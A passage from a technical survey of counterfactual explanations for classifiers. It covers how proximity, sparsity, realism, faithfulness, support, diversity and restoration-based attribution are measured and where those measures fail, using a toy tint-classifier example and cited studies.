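Researchers who want more than a flip usually also require a small edit, few changed features, a realistic result, support in the training data, or several different counterfactuals for one input. The tint classifier is a convenient test of these requirements because it uses only the tint. The table shows four edits that each flip the prediction for the earlier healthy image, which had a lesion size of 0.2, a tint of 0.3 and a brightness of 0.2. For the last column, suppose a typical diseased image has a lesion size of 0.8, a tint of 0.7 and a brightness of 0.8.

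| Edit | Result (lesion, tint, brightness) | Features changed | Distance from the original | Distance from a typical diseased image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rise in tint | (0.2, 0.51, 0.2) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Large rise in tint | (0.2, 0.9, 0.2) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Tint up, lesion and brightness slightly down | (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Everything up | (0.8, 0.7, 0.8) | 3 | 0.94 | 0 |

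An auditor would draw the right conclusion from either of the two edits that change only the tint, but neither distance column puts both at the top.

### Proximity and faint changes

Requiring a counterfactual to be close to the original rules out the crudest failures, such as returning a stored diseased image for a healthy one, a change of 0.94 when 0.21 would be enough to change the prediction. For tables that mix numbers and categories, Furman and colleagues combine the Euclidean distance between the numbers with a count of the categories that differ, weighted by the number of features of each type.

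An exact search for the smallest edit would return only the small rise in tint. In practice, researchers compare the average sizes of inexact edits, and the smaller of two such edits may change more features. In the table, the edit that also shrinks the lesion and darkens the picture is closer to the original than the large rise in tint. Amgoud and Cooper describe this as the difference between proximity and sparsity: an explainer that minimises distance may change many features if the overall change is small.

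Euclidean distance even shrinks when the same total change is spread over more features. A total change of $s$ shared equally among $k$ features has a length of $s/\sqrt{k}$, which is why faint noise came out closer than a redrawn mouth in the previous section. The sum of absolute differences doesn't shrink this way, but by that measure a single clear change is still no closer than 10,000 faint ones with the same total.

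### What sparsity counts

A sparse edit is more useful to an auditor than a small one. If only one feature changed, that feature caused the flip for this input, although it may have a different effect on other inputs, as with the skier on a mild day. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as one feature.

In tabular data, the columns largely determine what counts as one change. *FlowCF* (2026) reports the fraction of changed columns separately for categorical and numerical columns, and averages both over valid counterfactuals only. Counting changed columns treats a £1 change in income the same as a £15,000 change.

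There is no agreed unit for measuring sparsity in images. Luu and colleagues list under sparsity the pixel distance, how similar the two images' codes are in a separate network, COUT, and the number of attributes changed. The scanner's tint alters every pixel of a scan but only one attribute, while the single-pixel attack alters one pixel and no attribute that anyone would name. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a portrait turned by ninety degrees, which it calls sparse but not proximal.

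Counting the named attributes that an edit changes comes closest to what a viewer sees, but the count depends on which attributes are labelled. The celebrity portraits come with 40 labels, such as "Smiling", "Male" and "Eyeglasses". None of these describes a watermark, so an edit that changed only a planted watermark would count as changing nothing. Labels can also overlap, so adding lipstick may count as three changes, to lipstick, heavy makeup and attractiveness.

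*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instead measures the average number of text tags needed to build a valid counterfactual for an image. A person can at least read the tags. Larger changes flip more predictions, so a strict limit on the number of tags can lower validity.

### Why a realistic edit drifts towards the typical case

Realism excludes noise and results like the grade average of 8.4 in the law-school experiment. Current definitions refer to the target class in the data. *CounterFlow* calls an edited input plausible if its density among real members of the target class exceeds a fixed threshold. Furman and colleagues train a separate model of the data's density and report how likely the edited input is under that model.

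An explainer usually achieves realism by searching among the outputs of a generative model. Write $g$ for the part that turns a code $z$ into an image. The search is then

$$\min_{z'} \; \text{loss}\bigl(f(g(z')), y'\bigr) + \lambda \, \text{cost}\bigl(g(z')\bigr)$$

so every candidate is an image that $g$ can produce. The generative model has learned which features occur together. If strong tints nearly always came with large lesions in the training scans, there may be no code for a strong tint beside a small lesion, and the search then has to change both.

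When the explainer also favours likely members of the target class, a few lines of algebra show the pull. Let $\mu$ be the typical diseased image, and suppose the explainer minimises the squared distance from the original plus $\rho$ times the squared distance from $\mu$. (If real diseased images scatter evenly around $\mu$ in a bell curve, this second distance measures how unlikely an image is.) Ignoring the classifier for a moment, the minimum is

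$$x' = \frac{x + \rho\mu}{1 + \rho}$$

With $\rho = 2$ the healthy image becomes (0.6, 0.57, 0.6), and its lesion triples in size. The tint exceeds 0.5 even without the requirement to flip the prediction, so the explainer would have returned the same image without using the classifier. Like the edits of a cycle-GAN trained on its own, this edit shows how diseased scans differ from healthy ones, but not which of those differences the classifier uses.

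Bender and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for fidelity besides realism. The immediate surroundings of the edited image must also receive the new class, and the edit must run nearly perpendicular to the local decision boundary, so the cosine of the angle between the edit and that perpendicular should be close to 1. In the table at the start of this section, the cosine is 1 for both edits of the tint alone, 0.90 for the edit that shrinks the lesion, and 0.43 for the one that raises everything. The perpendicularity condition would therefore reject the edit that raises everything, although it scores best on realism. But Bender and colleagues say that nobody can check these conditions directly in a space with many dimensions, so they use the test with a second classifier instead.

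### Faithful and plausible counterfactuals

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show that a realistic image is weak evidence that a counterfactual is faithful to the classifier. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. A second method returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which searches the latent codes of a generative model, returned a recognisable 7. The network classified all three images as a 7 with high confidence. Altmeyer and colleagues doubt that the recognisable 7 is more faithful than the others, because it depends on the generative model as well as on the classifier.

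They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real members of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for that class. To sample the learned distribution, they start from a random input and move it in many small steps that raise the classifier's raw score for the target class, with a little noise added at each step. For a set $S$ of such samples,

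$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{dist}(x', s)$$

Implausibility is the same average over real examples of the class. Their own explainer, ECCCo, uses no generative model by default. It adds two penalties to the usual search, one for a low raw score and one for leaving the classifier unsure between classes.

The results below compare ordinary networks with networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, using a dataset of Californian house prices. Lower is better in both columns.

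| Classifier | Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks that also generate data | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

On the ordinary networks, REVISE halved implausibility and reduced unfaithfulness by 2%. ECCCo's edits were the most faithful and the least realistic, and Altmeyer and colleagues think they accurately reflect what those networks had learned. On the other networks, both explainers improved on both measures. Realistic edits are evidence about a classifier that has learned what realistic inputs look like, but REVISE's edits were equally realistic for the networks that hadn't.

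ECCCo leads on faithfulness partly because its search raises the same score used to generate the samples. The measure can also reward needless changes. The raw score of the tint classifier doesn't depend on the lesion, so the samples would contain lesions of every size from 0 to 1. The average distance to them is smallest for a lesion in the middle of that range, so an edit that enlarged the lesion from 0.2 to 0.5 would score as more faithful than one that left it unchanged.

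*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the classifier instead. It generates counterfactuals during training and steers the network towards making the faithful ones plausible too. This may help someone building a classifier, but an auditor has to explain one that is already in use.

### The learned boundary and the true one

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the learned boundary, where the classifier's decision changes, from the true boundary, where the correct label changes. An ordinary search stops soon after crossing the learned boundary. If the true boundary lies further on, an altered digit that the classifier labels as a 6 may still lack the features of a real 6. Cao and colleagues consider such a counterfactual uninformative and possibly misleading.

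LeapFactual works on an image's code in a generative model. Another network, trained on the labels that the classifier assigns, moves the code from one distribution to another, which removes information about its current class, and then back, which adds information about the target class. LeapFactual repeats this in small steps until the prediction flips. An optional second stage continues after the flip, with slightly longer steps back than out, so that the image takes on more of the target class. Cao and colleagues call the results of this stage reliable counterfactuals.

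They compared ordinary and reliable counterfactuals on photographs of galaxies in ten shape classes. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. They made both kinds of counterfactual for its training images and labelled each with its target class. Adding all the ordinary ones to the training set lowered accuracy to 79.7%, and adding all the reliable ones instead raised it to 82.4%. Training on the full set of real photographs gave 85.3%.

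The reliable counterfactuals evidently resembled their target classes better, which makes them better training data. But an auditor has reason to prefer the ordinary ones, because the classifier gets images between the two boundaries wrong, and the second stage moves the edit away from those images. The second stage also makes the edit larger. On handwritten digits, it raised the share of edits that reached the target class only from 98.7% to 99.1%, while the average relative change in the digit's area grew from 0.17 to 0.23.

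### Support from real examples

Classifiers also predict classes in regions where they had no training data, and a counterfactual can land in one. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class. In practice, the paper replaces the path with a chain of points, each less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the next and all in the same predicted class.

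To estimate how often unjustified counterfactuals occur, they sampled random points around each test input, out to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They grouped the points that the classifier assigned to that class into connected clusters, then widened the search to see whether each cluster connected to any training example.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
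|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (synthetic), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

They then ran three explainers on the inputs for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals returned were justified, depending on the explainer and the data.

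A valid counterfactual can still be far from real data. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) divides the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real example of its class by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour. For one flower, the ratio was 0.82 with one explainer and 12.98 with another, which had returned a point far from any data. A counterfactual can also be close to a real example but cut off from it by a decision boundary. With a classifier set up to create isolated pockets, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were cut off in this way.

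Justification excludes these pockets but not whole-input edits. The tint classifier has a single threshold, so all its "diseased" images form one connected region and every counterfactual is justified. Laugel and colleagues note that this is also true of any logistic regression. A stored training image is also justified, since it is connected to itself. Even adversarial examples seemed to satisfy the definition in experiments that Laugel and colleagues had not yet finished.

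Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, apply the idea of support to large pretrained networks. Such a network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a linear classifier uses it to decide the class. The embeddings that a linear classifier assigns to one class form a single region without gaps, so connectedness always holds. Gemou and colleagues therefore measure support by the distance from a point to its twentieth-nearest real example of the target class. Their search moves the embedding step by step within a fixed radius and ends in a supported flip, an unsupported flip in a region with few examples of the class, or no flip.

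Across models, the share of supported flips closely followed the overall flip rate, so separating supported from unsupported flips would seldom change a ranking of models, though it can identify a poor individual counterfactual. On chest X-rays, more searches ended without a flip and there were fewer supported flips than on the other data.

Flip rates varied widely between similarly accurate classifiers. On handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracy differed by one percentage point had flip rates 65 points apart. For one film-review network, retraining only the linear classifier from a different random start shifted the flip rate by up to 33 points, with no visible change in accuracy. The largest shift was 59 points, on film posters with plot summaries. These results concern embeddings, and Gemou and colleagues caution that flipping the prediction for an embedding does not guarantee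 a sensible image or text.

### Diversity and the trivial counterfactual

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, say that effective counterfactuals need to be diverse and to suggest changes the user can feasibly make. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe diverse sets as a way to deal with the fact that designers of explainers generally don't know what a particular user needs.

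Rodríguez and colleagues wanted diversity for a different reason. They observed that explainers for a smile classifier mostly add or remove a smile. They call a counterfactual trivial if it changes only the attribute that the label names, because it tells a practitioner nothing about the classifier's biases. Their explainer, DiVE, searches for several edits $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ of an image's code at once, and penalises pairs that point the same way:

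$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{\epsilon_i \cdot \epsilon_j}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert \, \lVert\epsilon_j\rVert} \right)^2}$$

The penalty is zero when all the edits are at right angles to one another, but each edit could still add a smile, because the generative model may use several coordinates for smiling.

As a remedy, they estimate how strongly each coordinate influences the classifier's output and assume that the most influential ones encode the named attribute. They divide the coordinates into groups and let each edit change only one group, so most edits must flip the prediction by changing other coordinates. A refined version groups coordinates that jointly affect the classifier.

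To score the result, they use a second network, based on one trained to recognise faces, as a judge of what the edited portrait really shows. An edit counts as non-trivial if the classifier and the judge disagree about it. These are the results for a classifier of perceived youth:

| Explainer | Non-trivial | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.74 |
| xGEM+ | 18.6% | 6.92 |
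| xGEM+ with DiVE's type of generative model | 34.6% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.81 |
| DiVE, grouped by influence | 43.0% | 4.82 |
| DiVE, grouped by joint influence | 51.1% | 4.58 |

The gain here came from keeping related coordinates together, and grouping by influence alone made no difference. Replacing only the generative model in xGEM+ with one that separates attributes better added 16 points.

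This score reverses the oracle score from the previous section by counting an edit as a success when it changes the classifier's prediction but not a second network's. Such an edit might reveal a shortcut, or it might be a meaningless adversarial change. DiVE's generative model makes an adversarial change less likely, but someone still has to look at the edit and name what changed.

A trivial counterfactual is not always a poor one, either. If a smile classifier uses only the mouth, a faithful counterfactual has to change the mouth. If a classifier relies mainly on a watermark, the most influential coordinates may encode the watermark, contrary to what DiVE assumes.

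### Whether the scores agree with one another and with people

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues compared measures of plausibility on the same counterfactuals. They ran five explainers on nine networks, six for handwritten digits and three for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each setting used 100 images, with each of the other classes as a target. The measures included IM1, which is a ratio of autoencoder errors, and the average structural similarity to real images of the target class. They added Moran's I, a statistic from geography that is close to 1 when neighbouring pixels have similar values and close to 0 when the pattern is random.

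| Measures compared | Value if they agreed perfectly | Digits (22,877 counterfactuals) | CIFAR-10 (12,353 counterfactuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and similarity to real images | −1 | 0.014 | −0.066 |
| Moran's I and similarity to real images | 1 | 0.262 | 0.170 |

The figures are rank correlations, so 0 means no relationship. The choice of measure can determine which explainer ranks best. On images of digits, the explainer that steers towards a prototype had the best IM1 score of the five explainers but the worst score on both other measures, and its images sometimes contained a checkerboard pattern. The same researchers devised IM1 and this explainer, which uses an autoencoder in its search.

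PIECE, an explainer designed for plausibility, was among the best on similarity and Moran's I. But it changed the prediction to the requested digit in only 27% of attempts, and its averages on both measures exclude the failures. It reached at least one other digit for 79% of images, so these averages come largely from the easier targets.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, researchers at Bielefeld University compared metric scores with people's ratings. They selected 85 valid counterfactuals from tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them on whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

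Of seven automatic scores, only the trust score was related to that average across all 85 counterfactuals, with a correlation of 0.307. It measures how much closer the edited input is to real examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. Sparsity, proximity, closeness to real data, diversity, the oracle score and completeness all had correlations weaker than 0.1. (Diversity here means that the features changed within one counterfactual are unrelated to each other, which is not what Mothilal and colleagues meant.)

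The overall figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The researchers conclude that people preferred small edits for mushrooms and fuller ones for obesity. However, the printed rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlations imply the opposite preferences. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more.

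Combining the scores did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and every kind that gave usable results predicted the ratings worse, on average, than guessing their mean. In the case they present in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

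Of the seven scores, only completeness uses an estimate of which features mattered to the original prediction. It adds up the estimated importance of the features that the edit changed and divides this by the total for the five most important features. Completeness had no overall relationship with the ratings, which is not surprising because participants were not asked what the classifier had used. Someone shown a portrait with only its watermark altered would probably find it an unsatisfying explanation for a predicted smile, even if the classifier had used only the watermark.

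## Undoing parts of an edit to find what changed the prediction

To find which part of an edit changed the prediction, an auditor can restore parts of the original input and rerun the classifier. In the scanner example, the whole-input edit changed a healthy image with a lesion size of 0.2, a tint of 0.3 and a brightness of 0.2 to (0.8, 0.7, 0.8). The classifier that uses only the tint then switched its prediction to "diseased". Restoring the lesion size gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.8), and the prediction stays "diseased". It also stays "diseased" when the brightness is restored as well, giving (0.2, 0.7, 0.2). Restoring only the tint gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.8), and the prediction returns to "healthy".

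These three queries show that the tint changed the prediction for this image and that the larger lesion had no effect. Unlike the flip rate, their results would differ for a classifier that used the lesion or the brightness.

### Copying the original back into a translated image

A photograph has too many pixels to restore them one by one, so Eckstein and colleagues use a map of the pixels that seem to matter. They start from their pairs of real images and cycle-GAN translations. To build the map, they adapt attribution methods that normally compare an image with a blank one, and compare it with its translation instead. For one of these methods, integrated gradients, the value for pixel $i$ is

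$$A_i = (x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{y'}}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x + \alpha(x' - x)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the translation and $f_{y'}$ the score for the target class. The integral averages how strongly the score responds to the pixel on the straight path between the two images, and the factor in front is how much the pixel changed. If the score depends only on the tint, the lesion and the brightness get exactly zero. The formula that Sobieski and Biecek used gave all three features the same value.

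The next step turns the map into a mask $m$ by selecting every pixel above a threshold. Eckstein and colleagues fill small gaps in the mask and blur its edges, so that copying leaves fewer visible seams. They then copy the selected pixels from the original into the translation, which gives a hybrid image $h$, and measure how far the score for the original class $y$ recovers:

$$h = m \circ x + (1 - m) \circ x' \qquad\qquad \Delta(m) = f_y(h) - f_y(x')$$

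Here $\circ$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask until it covers the whole picture. The map's score is the area under the curve of $\Delta$ against mask size. A high score means that restoring a few pixels recovers most of the original class's score. The single mask shown to a viewer uses the threshold at which $\Delta$ minus the mask's size is greatest. A mask that covers 5% of the image and recovers 0.7 is therefore chosen over one that covers 20% and recovers 0.8. This rule doesn't guarantee that the original prediction returns, so an auditor should check that it does.

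In the scanner example, suppose each of the three features takes up a third of the mask, and the score for "healthy" jumps from 0 to 1 when the tint is back. The area is then 0.83 for a map that ranks the tint first and 0.17 for one that ranks it last. The simplest map is the difference between the two images, which ranks features by how much they changed. The lesion and the brightness each changed by 0.6 and the tint by 0.4, so this map ranks the tint last.

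Eckstein and colleagues compared maps on handwritten digits (MNIST), the fly synapses and two synthetic datasets of simple shapes, Disc-A and Disc-B. The classifier has to tell whether the number of triangles is odd or even in Disc-A, and which of three shapes is missing in Disc-B.

| Dataset | Best map from both images | Plain difference | Best map from the original alone | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
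| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Random maps score well above zero because every mask eventually restores the whole original. On MNIST, the plain difference ties for best. Turning one digit into another mostly means adding and removing strokes on an empty background, and the classifier presumably depends on those strokes. On the synapses, the plain difference scores 0.16 below the best map, so many of the pixels that changed most had little effect on the classifier. How much a pixel changed is therefore a reasonable guide to its importance when the translation changes little besides what the classifier uses, but a poor one on images like the synapses, where experts can't spot the mistake by eye. COUT also relies on this guide, since it copies pixels in order of how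 much they changed.

Using the classifier's gradients didn't always help. Of the five maps made from both synapse images, only two scored clearly higher than the plain difference, at 0.75 and 0.79. The other three scored between 0.62 and 0.65. Grad-CAM, a popular method, scored 0.28 when applied to the original image alone, well below a random map.

### When restoring one feature changes nothing

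Restoring one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to change the prediction. Suppose the classifier uses only tint and lesion size, and predicts "diseased" when either exceeds 0.5. The whole-input edit raises the tint to 0.7 and the lesion size to 0.8. Restoring either one leaves the other above 0.5, so the prediction stays "diseased". An auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters.

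The remedy is to test sets of features. The table compares this classifier with the original one and with a third that predicts "diseased" only when both features exceed 0.5. Brightness does not affect the predictions of any of the three.

| "Diseased" requires | Lesion restored | Tint restored | Both restored | Smallest change that flips the original | Smallest restoration that undoes the flip |
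|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tint | diseased | healthy | healthy | tint | tint |
| High tint or large lesion | diseased | diseased | healthy | either one | both |
| High tint and large lesion | healthy | healthy | healthy | both | either one |

The last two columns show different things, and they match only for the classifier that uses one feature. The smallest change that flips the original is the smallest sufficient set, which the auditor finds by starting from the original and adding parts of the edit. The auditor finds the smallest restoration by starting from the edited input and removing parts of the edit. To learn everything that can support the new prediction in the second row, the auditor needs the restoration, because the smallest sufficient set contains only one of the two features. In the third row, the auditor needs the smallest sufficient set, because the restoration contains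 only one.

Eckstein and colleagues restore parts of the original image. Their successor method, QuAC (Adjavon, Eckstein and colleagues, 2024), instead pastes parts of the generated image into the real one to find a small set of changes that is enough to change the prediction. It replaces the separate cycle-GANs with one generator that takes the target class as an input. Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* explains that this generator sometimes makes unnecessary changes, and one example is a synapse whose membrane it altered. QuAC tries 100 thresholds for each attribution map, and the mask it chose for this synapse left the membrane out.

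The researchers used QuAC to investigate a systematic error. Kenyon cells, which help flies to smell, are known to release acetylcholine, but the classifier overwhelmingly assigned their synapses to dopamine. The researchers edited these images towards acetylcholine and recorded the changes in 100 high-scoring cases. Three of the common changes matched differences already found between dopamine and acetylcholine synapses that the classifier had labelled correctly. This suggests that Kenyon cell synapses resemble the dopamine synapses in the training data. One of the features, the length of the gap between the cells, is related to the number of partners a synapse has, which biologists can count. The 100 cases were the clearest ones, so the pattern may be less consistent overall.

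### What the search costs

With $k$ changed features, there are $2^k - 1$ sets to test. That is 7 for the scanner example and about a million for a table with 20 changed columns. If every pixel changes in a 128 by 128 picture, like those of the synapses, the number of sets has 4,933 digits.

No algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty in general. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) study the smallest set of original features that preserves the original prediction when all the others take fixed replacement values. If those values come from the counterfactual, this set is the smallest restoration. They prove that finding it is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so every known method can take exponentially long on some inputs. Getting reasonably close to the smallest size is hard in the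 same sense. Bassan and colleagues point out that these worst-case results don't directly limit how fast approximate methods run in practice.

Approximate methods do not guarantee finding the smallest set. *PAR* (2026), which generates advice for people refused by a classifier, tries restoring the changed features one at a time, keeps a restoration only if the result remains valid, and repeats until no more features can be restored. With 20 changed features, this takes at most 210 trials, but the answer can depend on the order. For the classifier that needs a high tint or a large lesion, the tint was the smallest change in the edit. If the procedure tries the tint first, it restores the tint, then the brightness, and reports the lesion as the only change needed. In the opposite order, it would report the tint. Both are sufficient sets, so an auditor who runs the procedure only once could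 miss a shortcut.

Another test needs fewer queries, only one per feature. It restores every feature except one and checks whether the prediction still flips, as *FASTER-CE* (2022) does when a user insists on changing a single feature. The test finds both the tint and the lesion for this classifier, but it misses both for the classifier that flips only when the two change together.

Another approach averages over every order in which the changed features can be restored. A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is here the share of orders in which restoring that feature is the step that brings back the original prediction. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applies this measure to a decision that depends on four yes-or-no features. The original prediction holds when the first feature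 is present together with either the second or both the third and the fourth. The counterfactual removes all four, along with a fifth that has no effect. The shares are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12 for the first four features, in order, and 0 for the fifth.

Albini and colleagues call the first feature necessary, meaning that restoring it would undo the flip. In their example, restoring it alone doesn't undo the flip, because the other three relevant features are still missing. No single restoration does, so someone testing one feature at a time would have dismissed all five. The first feature is necessary in the weaker sense that no combination of restorations undoes the flip without it.

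Shapley values also don't show whether the tint or the lesion was enough on its own to change the prediction or the classifier needed both, a difference the table above does show. If either is enough, the prediction reverts only when the second of them is undone. If both are needed, it reverts as soon as the first is undone. Either feature can be undone first, so each gets half the credit in both cases. An auditor can see from these shares which features matter, but not whether one of them could have changed the prediction alone. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common attribution methods do not reliably identify either the sufficient features or the necessary ones.

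### Small edits built from the classifier's own evidence

An explainer can also avoid the clean-up by making a small edit from the start. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a method for scans and skin photographs that uses no generative model. For an image classified as healthy, the method retrieves the most similar image classified as diseased. It identifies beforehand which pixels led to the diseased classification, by covering different combinations of regions and recording which combinations left the prediction unchanged. It then places a small rectangle at the same position on the healthy image and gradually shifts the values inside it towards those of the diseased pixels. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

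The researchers compare two ways of choosing the responsible pixels. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set that keeps the prediction when everything else is covered. A complete explanation must also change the prediction when only that set is covered, so it is usually larger. If a high tint or a large lesion alone is enough for a prediction of "diseased", either one is a sufficient explanation, but a complete explanation must include both.

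The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that existing classifiers had labelled negative. The version with complete explanations did best when edits had to stay close to the original. It flipped 85% of the brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. On the skin photographs, two generative explainers and a version that pasted in the whole explanation flipped more predictions once larger changes were allowed, but often by replacing much of the picture. One of the generative explainers, a GAN, turned different patients into images that looked very similar, much like an explainer that returns a stored prototype.

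In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and changing a small patch of the image was enough to make it predict one. That result is useful to an auditor even though the edited patch doesn't look like a tumour. It doesn't show that the patch is in the most important place, because its position comes from another patient's scan. The evaluation measured only whether the prediction changed and how much the image changed, so these small edits need checking on a second classifier. The published procedure smooths the patch after querying the classifier for the last time, so an auditor should run the classifier once more on the finished image.

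### Hybrids that look like no real image

Undoing part of an edit produces a mixture of the original and the edited version that may resemble nothing in the training data. Bassan and colleagues warn that a classifier's response to such inputs can mislead, and that a search for the smallest set may make this worse because it tests so many such inputs. If restoring a patch of the original brings back the original prediction, the patch may have contained the relevant feature, or the classifier may have responded to the seam around it.

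Copying from a paired image reduces the problem. Covering a region with black introduces a shape that no microscope would produce, but the translated synapse has the same position and background as the original, so pieces copied between them roughly fit. Pieces from unrelated photographs fit much worse. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that explains bird classifiers by swapping regions between photographs of two species. The method divides the classifier's internal representation of each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, tries all 2,401 ways of replacing one cell with a cell from the other bird, keeps the swap that raises the target class's score most, and repeats until the prediction changes. It can replace a wing with a head because it doesn't require the swapped cells to show the same body part.

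Vandenhende and colleagues add a second network, trained without labels, that estimates whether two cells show the same part of the body, and favour swaps between matching parts. People who used the resulting explanations to learn to tell bird species apart did better than people who used the earlier ones. In an audit, however, this constraint makes it harder to find out whether the classifier would change its decision if a head appeared where a wing should be.

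Requiring hybrids to be realistic creates the same tension. *PAR* has a repair step for features that depend on one another. When it undoes an increase in a cause, it also undoes the increase in its effects, so an applicant isn't told to get older without getting the degree that takes those years. This is right for advice, but in the scanner example, the hybrid that settled the question had a strong tint and a small lesion. If the hospital's data never contain that combination, rejecting it as unrealistic would remove the only test that separates the two features.

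It is better to keep the hybrid and check whether the seam affects the prediction. One way is to copy a patch from a second image of the target class into the counterfactual, using the same mask. This creates much the same seam but adds nothing from the original class. If the original prediction still returns, the copying caused it. Bassan and colleagues instead train networks on mixed inputs so that these inputs are no longer unfamiliar. That helps someone building a new classifier, but not someone who has to explain an existing one.

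### Editing one component at a time

In a real scan, a mask can't separate the tint from the lesion because they share the same pixels. Colour, lighting, artistic style and a person's apparent age also share pixels with other features. To undo a change to only one of these properties, the explainer has to work in a representation where that property has its own coordinate.

Bender and colleagues make such edits in their 2026 paper. A pretrained network turns the image into a list of numbers $z$, and a dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in that space, each intended to stand for one visual concept. An edit changes one component by $\delta_k$, and a generative model renders the result as a picture:

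$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

The component may move only as far as the largest or smallest value seen in real images. To predict which edits will work, Bender and colleagues fit a linear imitation of the classifier, $P(z) = w \cdot z + b$. An edit changes its score by $\delta_k\,(w \cdot v_k)$, so the step that just reaches the decision boundary is

$$\delta_k^{\star} = -\frac{P(z)}{w \cdot v_k}$$

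If the permitted step is at least this long, the edit counts as a flip in the representation. This check takes almost no compute, but its result describes the imitation, and no one has yet seen a picture.

A flip in the representation is verified if the real classifier also changes its prediction on the rendered picture and the chosen component has moved in the intended direction when the pretrained network encodes that picture again. For a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, a component automatically named "hertfordshire" had 309 flips in the representation, the second highest number, but only 4 were verified. The component for a jet of water had 444 flips in the representation. The real classifier changed its prediction on 109 of the rendered pictures, and the component had demonstrably moved in 92 of those. An auditor who relied only on flips in the representation would have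 treated the two components as similarly important.

The two counts can differ for several reasons. The imitation is linear, but the real classifier may not be. The renderer may fail to show the change or show something else. Bender and colleagues suspect that photographs of two kinds of object fall into many separate clusters, so a straight step often lands between them, but they haven't tested this.

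The second check confirms only that the intended component moved, so other components may have moved with it even in a verified flip. In the freight-car example from earlier, the classifier's prediction changed and the "tracks" component rose, but the edits often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails. Bender and colleagues used a stricter rule when they inspected the dictionary for a synthetic dataset of pictures containing several numbers. They removed one number and kept the edited picture only if only the component for that number had switched off. This rule would probably reject most edits to photographs, but the remaining flips would be much better evidence.

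As the blond-hair portraits showed, changing one component often isn't enough to change the prediction when a classifier relies on two cues. For dictionaries with many overlapping components, Bender and colleagues therefore allow edits that lower one component and raise another. A dictionary of 6,144 components has nearly 38 million such pairs, which is too many to test with rendered pictures.

### Necessity and sufficiency across many images

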